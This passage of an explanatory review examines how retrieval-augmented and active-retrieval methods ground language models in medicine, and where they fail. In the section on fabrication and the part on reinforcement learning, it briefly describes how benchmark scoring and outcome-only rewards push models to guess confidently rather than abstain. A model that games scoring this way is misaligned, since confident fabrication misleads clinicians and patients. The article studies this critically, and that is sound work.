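# Retrieval-augmented and active-retrieval generation in science and medicine: how it grounds language models and where it fails

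## What is retrieval-augmented generation, and why should it reduce fabrication?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a search system fetches passages from a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested it mostly on general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the collection. Developers have since applied it widely in medicine, for clinical question answering, trial screening, triage and diagnosis. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, attribute this interest to the fact that guidelines and drug information change often and that a recommendation is of little use to a clinician without evidence to back it. Basic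 RAG searches once, before the model starts writing, while active retrieval can also search during writing.

### Where language models fabricate

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, which developers set by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights alone.

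A language model generates a drug's dose by predicting likely text, not by looking it up in a table. If the training text paired the drug with its dose thousands of times, the model gives the right number nearly all the probability, but if the pairing occurred once, it spreads the probability over several plausible doses and states one of them as fluently as it would state a fact. Such output is usually called hallucination, a term that covers both false content and content unsupported by the documents supplied to the model.

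Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this intuition into a mathematical bound. They consider facts that no pattern predicts, such as birthdays. For a model fresh from pretraining, the first stage of training, they prove that

error rate ≥ singleton rate − correction terms

where the singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. One of the correction terms measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the real frequencies, and it leaves a way out. A model that printed "I don't know" for every unfamiliar birthday would make no such errors, though it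 would no longer match the statistics of its training text. Later training could instil that habit. Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring works against it: nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so under those rules a guess costs nothing and sometimes pays.

Like a person's birthday, much of what clinicians and scientists ask for can't be inferred from other information. A model can't work out from a drug's name whether the dose is 5 mg or 50 mg, or from a trial's title what its hazard ratio was. Fabrication should therefore be worst where knowledge is rare, recent or precise, and measurements mostly support this.

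In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders and checked all 176 references by hand. The model had invented 6% of the references on major depression, which is heavily studied, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which are less studied. Six reviews is a small sample, but the gap is large. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found a similar divide between two kinds of drug facts. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five-option questions. Accuracy on indications (what a drug treats) rose from 31.5% in the smallest model to 49.8% in the largest. Accuracy on contraindications (who must not take it) stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, where chance is 20%. Even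 the largest of these models is small by current standards, so larger models may do better on contraindications. Still, research reviewed in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found that larger models also recall rare facts much less well than common ones.

The extreme case is a term that appears nowhere. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined real terms into more than 60,000 non-existent ones (including the medical term "levamisole dermatitis") and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on the rest. The models neither rejected the term nor abstained in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Clinical questions are usually of the second kind, because someone who asks about a drug's dose already assumes that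 the drug exists.

Language models struggle with recent knowledge partly because it is rare. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, each about a point on which a newer clinical guideline had replaced an older one. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines became more recent, rather than dropping sharply at the date when a model's training data end. The researchers think this is probably because newer guidelines appear less often in the training text.

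Chatbots are especially prone to error in the precise details of references. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* covers 2,736 references that the chatbot supplied for orthopaedic recommendations. It had invented 7.13% of them outright, and only 49.34% were correct in every element. It got the publication year wrong in 7% of references but the PubMed number, an arbitrary string of digits, wrong in 37%.

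### Factuality and faithfulness

Two standards apply to an answer written from documents. Factuality is agreement with the world. Faithfulness is agreement with the documents supplied.

Obesity guidelines show how an answer's faithfulness to its source can differ from its factual accuracy. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity has revised its guideline several times as new drugs arrived, and Guan and colleagues use it to illustrate how a treatment that suited the 2018 version may no longer be recommended in the 2024 version. Suppose a physician asks which treatment the society recommends today, and the search returns the 2018 text. If the model reports that text accurately, its answer is faithful because it matches the passage, but it is false. If the model instead gives the 2024 recommendation from its weights, the answer is factual but unfaithful, and a reader who follows the citation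 will find a document that contradicts it.

Retrieval works directly on faithfulness alone, by giving the model something to be faithful to. Factuality follows only if the documents are right.

### The pipeline, step by step

Someone first chooses the collection of documents the system will search. Lewis and colleagues used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Medical systems draw on clinical guidelines, PubMed abstracts, textbooks or a hospital's own protocols. This choice limits what the system can retrieve, and therefore how good the answers based on it can be.

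Software then cuts the documents into passages, the units that the system will index, rank and show to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. Short passages isolate a fact but can separate a dose from the condition attached to it ("in patients with renal impairment"), while longer ones keep the context but include more irrelevant text. Section headings can mislead. When Rayeed and colleagues searched US drug labels for contraindications listed in a reference database, the section headed "Contraindications" contained only 2.6% of them, against 22.9% for the whole label. A system that indexed only that section would miss most of the safety facts, which were under other headings, such as the boxed warning and the section on specific populations.

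Next comes the index, which exists in two main kinds. BM25, the standard word-based method, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query:

score = Σ idf(w) · f · (a + 1) / (f + a · (1 − b + b · L / M))

The sum runs over the words w of the query. The term idf(w) is large for words that are rare in the collection, f counts how often w occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, M is the average length, and a and b are tuning constants. A rare word therefore adds more to the score than a common one, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages get no advantage merely from containing more words. BM25 is good at finding an exact drug name, but it misses a passage about "blood thinners" when the query contains "anticoagulants".

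An embedding index deals with that problem. A neural network converts each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The same network, or a related one, converts the question. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their vector lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the system can embed the passages in advance, a search over millions of them takes little time.

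Which kind of search works better depends on the task. In development tests by Lewis and colleagues, switching from BM25 to embeddings raised exact-match accuracy on real search-engine questions from 31.8% to 44.0%. On a fact-checking task, BM25 did slightly better, 75.1% to 74.5%, perhaps because the claims were full of names. Medical queries tend to combine a lay description of a symptom with the exact name of a drug, which is a good reason to run both searches and merge the results.

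Many systems then rerank the passages they retrieved. An embedding search compares a summary of the question with a summary of each passage that the system made before anyone asked the question. A reranker is a network that takes the question and one passage together and outputs a relevance score, so it can give a low score to a passage about the right drug in the wrong patients. It has to run once for every pair, so developers apply it only to the few dozen passages that the search ranked highest.

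The last steps are prompting and generation. The software pastes the top k passages (Kim and colleagues used sixteen) into the prompt, usually numbered, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then produces tokens as before, except that each token's probability now also depends on the pasted text, so a dose stated in the prompt becomes a very probable continuation. To cite a passage, the model prints its number because that number is a likely next token, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to match the passage the sentence came from.

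### A dosing question

A physician asks what dose of apixaban, an anticoagulant, an 84-year-old who weighs 55 kg should take for atrial fibrillation. The collection holds four candidate passages, and their similarities to the question are invented for this example.

| Passage | Content | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Atrial fibrillation: 2.5 mg twice daily if the patient meets two of three criteria (age 80 or over, weight 60 kg or less, serum creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more) | 0.83 |
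| B | Atrial fibrillation: the usual dose is 5 mg twice daily | 0.79 |
| C | Clots in the deep veins: 10 mg twice daily for seven days, then 5 mg twice daily | 0.76 |
| D | Warfarin in atrial fibrillation: how often to test the blood | 0.52 |

With k set to 2, the system pastes A and B into the prompt. The model cites A and writes that the patient should take 2.5 mg twice daily because age and weight meet two of the three criteria.

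The passages' scores are close, so a different phrasing of the question could have ranked both B and C above A. The model would then have had only those two passages to work from, and the natural answer would have been 5 mg twice daily, with a citation to B. That answer would have been faithful to the passages, but the dose would have been twice the correct one.

### The original formula, and how current systems depart from it

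Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as a single probability. With x for the question, y for the answer and z for a passage,

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top k passages. P(z | x) comes from the retriever, which takes the exponential of the dot product of the two embeddings and scales the results into probabilities. P(y | x, z) comes from the generator, and is the probability of the full answer given the question and that one passage.

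In the apixaban case, suppose the retriever assigns passage A a probability of 0.55 and passage B 0.45. The generator assigns "2.5 mg twice daily" a probability of 0.90 given A and 0.10 given B, so its total probability is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.54. If "5 mg twice daily" has a probability of 0.05 given A and 0.85 given B, its total is 0.41. The lower dose is still more likely, but passage B, which is true but incomplete, has raised the probability of the higher dose from 0.05 with A alone to 0.41.

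This version, RAG-Sequence, bases each candidate answer on one passage at a time. A variant, RAG-Token, computes the sum separately for each token, so a single answer can draw on several passages. For both, Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the generator together on pairs of questions and answers. They didn't need to label the relevant passages, because training gave more weight to passages that made the right answer more probable. When they froze the retriever, RAG-Sequence's accuracy on the search-engine questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%.

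Most current systems still retrieve passages to inform the answer, but they don't use the original RAG formula. The retriever and the language model usually come from different developers, who never trained them together. The software ranks the passages, typically discards their similarity scores, and puts all the chosen passages into one prompt. The model can then treat one passage as an exception to a rule in another, whereas RAG-Sequence scores the answer against each passage separately and adds up the results. But the passages no longer have explicit weights. A passage that scored 0.52 enters the prompt in the same way as one that scored 0.83, and how much each contributes depends on computations inside the model that nobody can read directly. This is one reason Kim and colleagues had medical experts grade retrieval, the selection of evidence and the final answer as separate stages.

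### Three promises and four assumptions

Retrieval should help most where parametric knowledge is weakest. One such area is recent information, since editing a document collection takes far less work than retraining a model. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They built an index from Wikipedia as it stood on each date and asked the same model who held each post. With the index that matched the year, the model got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong index, it got 12% and 4%. Swapping the index updated the answers without retraining, but the low scores also show how closely the system follows an outdated index.

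Retrieval should also make models more precise on rare facts, because a number that occurred once in the training text is as easy to copy from a passage as a famous one. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage with each question. When the passage contained the name of the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 points on indications. The models had lacked the safety facts but could use them when a passage supplied them.

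Retrieval also makes answers checkable. A reader can open the cited passage and compare, which nobody can do with a set of weights.

All of this depends on four assumptions: the evidence is in the collection, the search finds it, the model uses it, and the evidence is sound. If each assumption held independently for 90% of questions, all four would hold for about two-thirds of them (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In medicine, studies of whether retrieval improves accuracy have had mixed results.

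Precision on rare facts depends most on the collection being searched, because a fact missing from the training text may be missing from the collection for the same reason. Across 574 drugs, Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia and a set of PubMed abstracts together contained 29% of the sampled indications but only 16% of the contraindications, even though half of the PubMed searches were specifically for harms. They matched exact or alternative names, so both figures are probably too low. The matching method is less likely to explain the gap between the figures, since it found no such gap in the official drug labels.

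For an answer to be current, the search must rank the new document above the old one. Two editions of a guideline share most of their wording, so BM25 and embeddings have little to distinguish them by.

Citations do not make an answer checkable if the model did not use the cited sources. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system tested by Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Those answers had to draw on the model's weights, which continue to influence the output after retrieval and can produce a fabrication as readily as a fact. Kalai and colleagues add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because standard scoring rewards guessing when the search is inconclusive.

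The basic pipeline relies on the retrieved passages being sound but does nothing to test whether they are. BM25, cosine similarity and rerankers all measure how well a passage matches a question, and a superseded guideline can be a perfect match.

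## How does a model decide when to search and what to search for?

The basic pipeline searches once, using the user's question as the query. This works when the question already names what needs to be looked up, as the apixaban question did, but it works badly when one fact must be established before the next can be looked up. For example, if a physician describes a patient's symptoms and asks for a treatment, the system must first infer a diagnosis and then find a treatment for it, as Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine with Iterative Follow-up Questions*. But the retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the query, which contains only symptoms, and the right treatment guideline may share almost no words with it.

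A single search may also miss information that a long answer needs. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, give the example of a summary of Joe Biden's life, where passages retrieved for his name may not cover his education or the date he announced his campaign. Searching again at every sentence, with the previous sentence as the query, is of limited help because the next sentence is often about something else. In their test on questions that require two linked facts, the system got 39.0% exactly right when it searched with the previous sentence and 48.8% when it searched with a draft of the next one.

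### FLARE, step by step

Jiang and colleagues built this idea into FLARE (forward-looking active retrieval), which needs no extra training, only access to the model's token probabilities. The system first searches with the user's question and then writes the answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence, the model produces a draft from the question and the answer so far, with no retrieved passages in the prompt. The software compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ and applies this rule:

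next sentence = the draft, if every token has probability ≥ θ

next sentence = a version rewritten with new passages, otherwise

When the probability of any token in a draft sentence falls below the threshold θ, the software turns the draft into a query, retrieves passages and places them in front of the question, and the model writes the sentence again. Each new search replaces the old passages, which keeps the prompt short. At θ = 0 the system never searches during writing, and at θ = 1 it searches at every sentence.

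Searching with the draft sentence is risky because the draft may contain the error that the search should correct. If it wrongly says that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, a search for the whole sentence will favour pages about that university. FLARE can reduce this risk in two ways. It can delete every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, and search with the rest. Or it can have a language model write a question that each low-probability phrase would answer, search with each question, and interleave the results. On the two-fact questions, deleting tokens with β = 0.4 raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0%. The two methods performed about equally well where Jiang and colleagues compared them directly.

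The original FLARE experiments, from 2023, used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and at most 500 questions per dataset, none of them medical. Accuracy on the two-fact questions was 28.2% without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. On ambiguous questions that call for longer answers, FLARE scored only slightly higher than a single search (41.3% against 40.0%). On yes/no questions about common sense, one search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%, though the benefit shrank once more than half of the sentences triggered a search. Neither FLARE nor a single search brought a significant gain on open-ended requests for explanations.

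### A dosing sentence that triggers a search, and one that does not

The apixaban patient from the earlier example should receive 2.5 mg twice daily, but the model wrongly drafts: "At 84 years and 55 kg, the patient should take apixaban 5 mg twice daily." The table gives invented probabilities for the second half of this sentence in two cases. In both, θ is 0.5, β is 0.4, and every earlier token has a probability of at least θ.

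| Token | Probability spread over several doses | Probability concentrated on one dose |
|---|---|---|
| should | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| take | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| apixaban | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| mg | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| twice | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| daily | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the first case, the model gives "5" a probability of 0.38, "2.5" 0.34 and "10" 0.28. The probability of the drafted dose is below θ, so the software searches. It is also below β, so the software removes the wrong dose from the query but keeps the age, weight and drug. The alternative query would be "What dose of apixaban should an 84-year-old patient who weighs 55 kg take?" Either query could retrieve the passage with the age, weight and creatinine criteria, and the model could then rewrite the sentence with 2.5 mg.

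In the second case, only the probability of the dose changes. The lowest value in the sentence is now 0.76, so every token passes and the software accepts the draft. No search takes place during writing, and the patient gets twice the correct dose. A probability like 0.93 for the wrong dose is plausible, since training text probably pairs apixaban with its usual dose far more often than with the reduced one.

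Catching the error would require raising the threshold θ above 0.93, but then "should" and "take" would also trigger searches, merely because other wordings were possible. Because every token is tested, long sentences are more likely to trigger a needless search. If each token in a 25-token sentence had an independent 2% chance of falling below the threshold because of wording alone, the sentence would have about a 40% chance of triggering a needless search (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40).

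### Why the trigger depends on calibration

Jiang and colleagues explicitly base FLARE on the assumption that large models tend to be well calibrated, so low probability often indicates missing knowledge. A calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.9. In *QuCo-RAG*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption and argue that training after pretraining often worsens calibration by encouraging decisive answers.

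Strictly, a threshold doesn't require calibrated probabilities, only that wrong statements get lower scores than right ones. If a model's probabilities were all too high by the same amount, the developer could raise θ to compensate. The usual measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) recalibrated a model's confidence scores without changing their order, and the retrieval decisions stayed the same in all 50 combinations of setting and signal that they checked. The dosing error is a ranking failure because the wrong dose scores higher than correct but loosely worded text.

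### Training the model to request passages

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, replaced the probability test with a trained decision. They added special "reflection tokens" to the model's vocabulary, which the model generates between sentences just as it generates words. There are four types, which cover

- whether to retrieve (yes, no or continue)
- whether a passage is relevant to the question
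- whether the passage supports the new sentence fully, partly or not at all
- how useful the response is, from 1 to 5.

GPT-4 first labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples of each type. The researchers trained a critic model to imitate those labels and used it to insert reflection tokens, along with retrieved passages, into a larger body of training text. They then trained the final model to predict that text, so it no longer needs the critic when it answers. If it generates "yes" at the start of a sentence, the software retrieves several passages and the model writes one candidate sentence from each. The software ranks the candidates by

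score = p(sentence | question, answer so far, passage) + Σ w · s

The sum covers relevance, support and usefulness. Each s is the probability of the best label relative to the other labels of its type, and the developer sets each weight w. The developer can also make the system search whenever the relative probability of "yes" exceeds a chosen threshold. Setting a lower threshold for medicine than for creative writing makes the system search more often in medicine, without retraining.

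GPT-4 assigned the retrieval labels by judging whether outside documents would improve a response. A model trained on these labels therefore learns which kinds of request call for a search, rather than which facts its own weights lack. This helps with the dosing sentence because a model that has learned to retrieve for every question about doses would do so no matter how high a probability it gave to "5".

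The drawback is that the labels have to suit the field. In *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found the original critic unsuitable for biomedical text and built a new version, Self-BioRAG. They had GPT-4 label 5,000 of about 120,000 biomedical instructions, then trained a critic on those labels and used it to label the rest. Filtering out faulty labels left 84,000 instructions. They also replaced the general retriever with MedCPT, which was trained on 255 million query-article pairs from PubMed's search logs. MedCPT retrieves ten passages each from PubMed abstracts, full-text papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks, and a reranker keeps the best ten overall.

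Self-BioRAG beat the best open model of 7 billion parameters or fewer by an average of 7.2 points on three medical multiple-choice benchmarks. Jeong and colleagues found that training on biomedical instructions contributed most, so the gain is weak evidence that letting the model decide when to retrieve helps. *URAG* (2026) compared retrieval methods more directly by running several on Llama-3.1-8B. Among them were Self-RAG, which decides when to retrieve, and HyDE, which always searches, using a hypothetical passage written by the model as its query. On scientific claims, accuracy was 45% without retrieval, 70% with Self-RAG and 72% with HyDE. On health claims, the figures were 45%, 51% and 53%. Retrieval improved accuracy on both, but deciding when to retrieve gave no visible further benefit.

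### Entropy, attention and internal directions

Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, kept FLARE's reliance on uncertainty but tried to stop unimportant words from triggering searches. DRAGIN gives each generated token the score

score = H · a · s

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that position, −Σ p log p. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. The factor a is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to this one. Attention is how a language model uses earlier tokens when it computes later ones. The factor s is 0 for stopwords such as "the" and 1 for all other tokens. A score above a threshold triggers a search.

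DRAGIN also uses the attention weights to build the query. It takes the words the uncertain token attends to most, from anywhere earlier in the text, and puts them in their original order. In a long answer about the apixaban patient, the query could therefore include the patient's body weight from three paragraphs earlier, which a query made from the latest sentence would miss. DRAGIN then cuts the answer off at the uncertain token, adds the retrieved passages and has the model continue.

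This reduces needless searches and improves queries, but it still misses the confident dosing error. Using natural logarithms, the entropy at "5" is 1.09 when the probability is spread over three doses, but only 0.25 when "5" has a probability of 0.93 and "2.5" has the remaining 0.07. If the attention is the same, the more dangerous case gets less than a quarter of the score. Min and colleagues give a real example in which DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to an invented film director's name and high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question.

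Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CTRLA* that uncertain output and missing knowledge do not always occur together. A model may generate "I don't know" with high probability, even though this is when it should search. It may also spread its probability over several wordings of a correct answer. They instead use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

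The researchers ran the same statements through the model twice, instructing it to pretend to be a confident person the first time and an unconfident one the second, and subtracted the unconfident hidden states from the confident ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the main axis along which these differences vary, the "confidence direction". While the model writes, the software takes the dot product of each token's hidden states with this direction, averages over the layers, rescales the result and subtracts a threshold. A negative value on any new content word triggers a search. The researchers extracted an honesty direction in the same way and added a multiple of it to the hidden states to make the model less likely to fabricate.

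CtrlA did better than earlier adaptive methods in tests of general knowledge, but it is hard to predict whether it would catch the dosing error. The direction comes from confident and unconfident statements written by GPT-4, so it may reflect an assured tone as much as actual knowledge.

### Counting training text, and fetching ahead

QuCo-RAG, a system by Min and colleagues, uses an index of a training corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, instead of the model's own signals, to decide when to search. Before writing, it searches when the names in the question average fewer than 1,000 occurrences in that corpus. After each sentence, a small model extracts the pairs of entities that the sentence links. If any pair never occurs together within a window of 1,000 tokens in the corpus, the system searches and rewrites the sentence. This catches invented connections between real things, even when the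 wording is fluent. It would not catch an incorrect apixaban dose of 5 mg, because "apixaban" and "5 mg" often occur together. Min and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence does not show that a claim is correct.

All these methods pause generation while they search. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small network to start the search early. It uses the model's hidden states and attention over the last 16 tokens to estimate the probability that entropy will cross a threshold within the next ten. If a search looks likely, a second component can wait up to five tokens for an unfinished phrase to become specific enough. A third component writes the query, and the search runs while the model keeps generating text.

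The network predicted threshold crossings with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for current entropy alone. The average time per answer fell from 9.2 to 5.2 seconds, and accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, was almost unchanged (68.7% against 69.2%). False alarms made up 38.7% of the early searches, although the system later used most of the passages they fetched. Because the method predicts uncertainty rather than error, it can't anticipate the model's confident errors.

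### Follow-up questions and learned search

The treatment question at the start of this section needs a chain of searches more than a better threshold, and Xiong and colleagues built i-MedRAG to produce such a chain. In each of m rounds, the model writes n search questions and an ordinary RAG system answers them. The software adds the questions and answers to a history, which the model uses to write the next round's questions and, after the last round, its final answer. For a patient with unexplained symptoms, the first round can establish the likely diagnosis and the second can ask how to treat it. The history holds the model's short answers but not the retrieved passages, so a wrong answer in the first round may distort the later questions and the final answer.

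On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions built around patient cases, GPT-3.5 scored 66.6% with a single search and 69.7% with i-MedRAG. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 66.5% to 73.6%. On MMLU-Med, whose questions are simpler, both models gained only 0.4 points, and their accuracy levelled off or fell after one or two rounds. i-MedRAG also used more computation than the single search. Three rounds of three questions would take 13 calls to the model (three to write questions, nine to answer them and one for the final answer), while ordinary RAG takes one.

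In i-MedRAG, the developer fixes the number of search rounds. Researchers have since turned to reinforcement learning so that the model decides when to search and when to stop. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) attributes this shift to the difficulty of collecting enough good demonstrations of searching. In *Search-R1* (2025), the model can write a query between two markers at any point in its reasoning. The software runs the search and inserts the results, and the model then continues reasoning and can search again. Like *Search-R1*, *ReSearch* (2025) uses no examples of reasoning steps and rewards only the outcome.

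A common training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in other attempts less probable. If three of eight attempts are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the right attempts have an advantage of about +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Searches that tend to lead to right answers therefore become more common, even though nobody has specified when to search. *Search-R1* reports average relative improvements of 41% and 20% over RAG baselines for two models on general questions.

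Several groups adapted the approach to medicine in 2026. In *TrustMed-RL* (2026), the model can search a collection of 29.65 million passages, mostly PubMed abstracts, up to three times per case. The software excludes the article each case came from so that the model can't look up the answer. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) allows eight retrieval calls across guidelines, PubMed and a database of drugs and medical concepts. If the reward depends on whether the final answer is right, a lucky guess after a useless search scores as high as an answer taken from evidence. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (2026) therefore adds a reward from a classifier that tests whether passages support statements. Other systems, such as *SEMA-RAG* (2026), divide the work among cooperating agents.

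Training seems to matter more than the ability to search. In *AgenticRag-R1* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 84% on MedQA without search, 79% when prompted to alternate between reasoning and searching, and 87% after reinforcement learning. Another language model graded the answers, so these scores are best compared with one another rather than with other MedQA scores.

### Does choosing when to search beat simply searching?

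A selective system should be compared with a simple one that uses as many resources. Min and colleagues come close to this for biomedical research questions, since they report the resources each method used. They tested OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on PubMedQA, with retrieval from PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks.

| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
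| No retrieval | 55.2% | 0 | 40 |
| Search after every sentence | 61.1% | 5.74 | 436 |
| FLARE | 63.4% | 2.79 | 517 |
| DRAGIN | 55.2% | 1.69 | 139 |
| QuCo-RAG | 66.4% | 0.93 | 55 |

Technical vocabulary triggered searches in FLARE so often that FLARE used nine times as many tokens as QuCo-RAG. DRAGIN searched 1.69 times per question without any improvement. The results don't include a method that searches once before writing, which is the obvious comparison because QuCo-RAG averaged 0.93 searches per question.

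In Min and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, GPT-5-chat did worse when the system searched after every sentence than when it didn't search at all. It got 37.7% of the questions exactly right without retrieval, 42.9% with one search, and 19.0% with a search after every sentence.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the confidence trigger on medical questions. Qwen2.5-32B first answered 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three benchmarks without retrieval. The researchers measured its confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely options. They then gave it five documents per question from a collection of 10,000 and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

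| Benchmark | No retrieval | Always retrieve | AUROC of confidence | Helped / harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 | 23 / 17 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 | 11 / 13 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist level) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 | 66 / 13 |

Confidence separated right from wrong answers well on the two easier benchmarks, where retrieval made little difference. On the specialist questions, where retrieval added 11.2 points, confidence did no better than chance. The researchers tried every confidence threshold on those questions, and the best one always triggered retrieval. Four other signals, including the model's rating of its certainty and the agreement among five sampled answers, did no better on a subset of 200 questions. Some appeared to be worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.39, but only about 30 of the 200 answers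 were right, too few to rule out chance as the explanation. Statistical corrections raised the AUROC on the full set to 0.507 at most.

Stronger models don't reliably avoid the problem. She and colleagues asked five recent models to rate their own certainty, and the AUROC on specialist questions ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, it was close to chance even on MedQA. The tests used multiple-choice questions. The retrieval collection came from MedQA's training set, so a better-matched collection might change how much retrieval helps.

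A result from Dong and colleagues puts these numbers in perspective. They prove that, when budget is no constraint, a perfect choice between retrieving and not retrieving can beat the better of "always" and "never" by at most

min(share of answers that retrieval rescues, share that it spoils)

For the specialist questions this is 13 out of 500, or 2.6 points. For MedQA it is 3.4 points and for MMLU-Pro 2.2. These ceilings are approximate because the counts don't quite match the reported changes in accuracy. Even a flawless trigger would have improved accuracy only slightly on any of the three. Its main benefit would have been fewer searches, while a poor trigger could have lowered accuracy on the specialist questions by up to 11 points.

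Dong and colleagues also ran the strictest test with equal limits on retrieval, though on general questions. They let a confidence rule choose between zero, one and five passages, and compared it with the best fixed number, or random mixture of numbers, under the same cap on average passages per question. At an average of half a passage, the confidence rule scored 1.0 to 7.5 points higher in all seven settings. At one passage or more, its advantage remained substantial only when the system searched a large Wikipedia index, where retrieval often turned correct answers into wrong ones. Qwen3-32B's score on trivia questions, for example, fell from 68.2% without retrieval to 61.6% with five passages. Confidence was somewhat useful for predicting which questions a first passage would help, but almost useless for predicting which needed five instead of one.

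The trigger adds latency because the model must first answer without retrieval to produce a confidence score. On the trivia questions, this step took the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 milliseconds to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. To save time over always reading one passage, the trigger would have to skip retrieval for 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting. At equal latency, it kept its advantage in only three of the seven settings.

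Training may give models better signals for when to search. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence searched on 48.1% of general questions and outperformed FLARE and DRAGIN, which searched far more often. She and colleagues recommend that clinical systems retrieve by default until someone has validated the search trigger on questions as hard as those the system will handle. Repeated searching also needs such validation. On questions about patients' records, *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that agentic retrieval, in which the model directs the search itself, recovered no more facts than an ordinary embedding search.

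## Does retrieval make scientific and clinical answers more accurate?

The fairest test gives one model the same questions with and without retrieved passages, so that any change in accuracy comes from the passages. In such a test by She and colleagues on medical exam questions, retrieval raised accuracy on two sets and slightly lowered it on the third. Results on clinical guidelines, radiology and dentistry have been just as mixed, and some of the largest gains come from tests whose design favours retrieval.

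### Early tests in medicine

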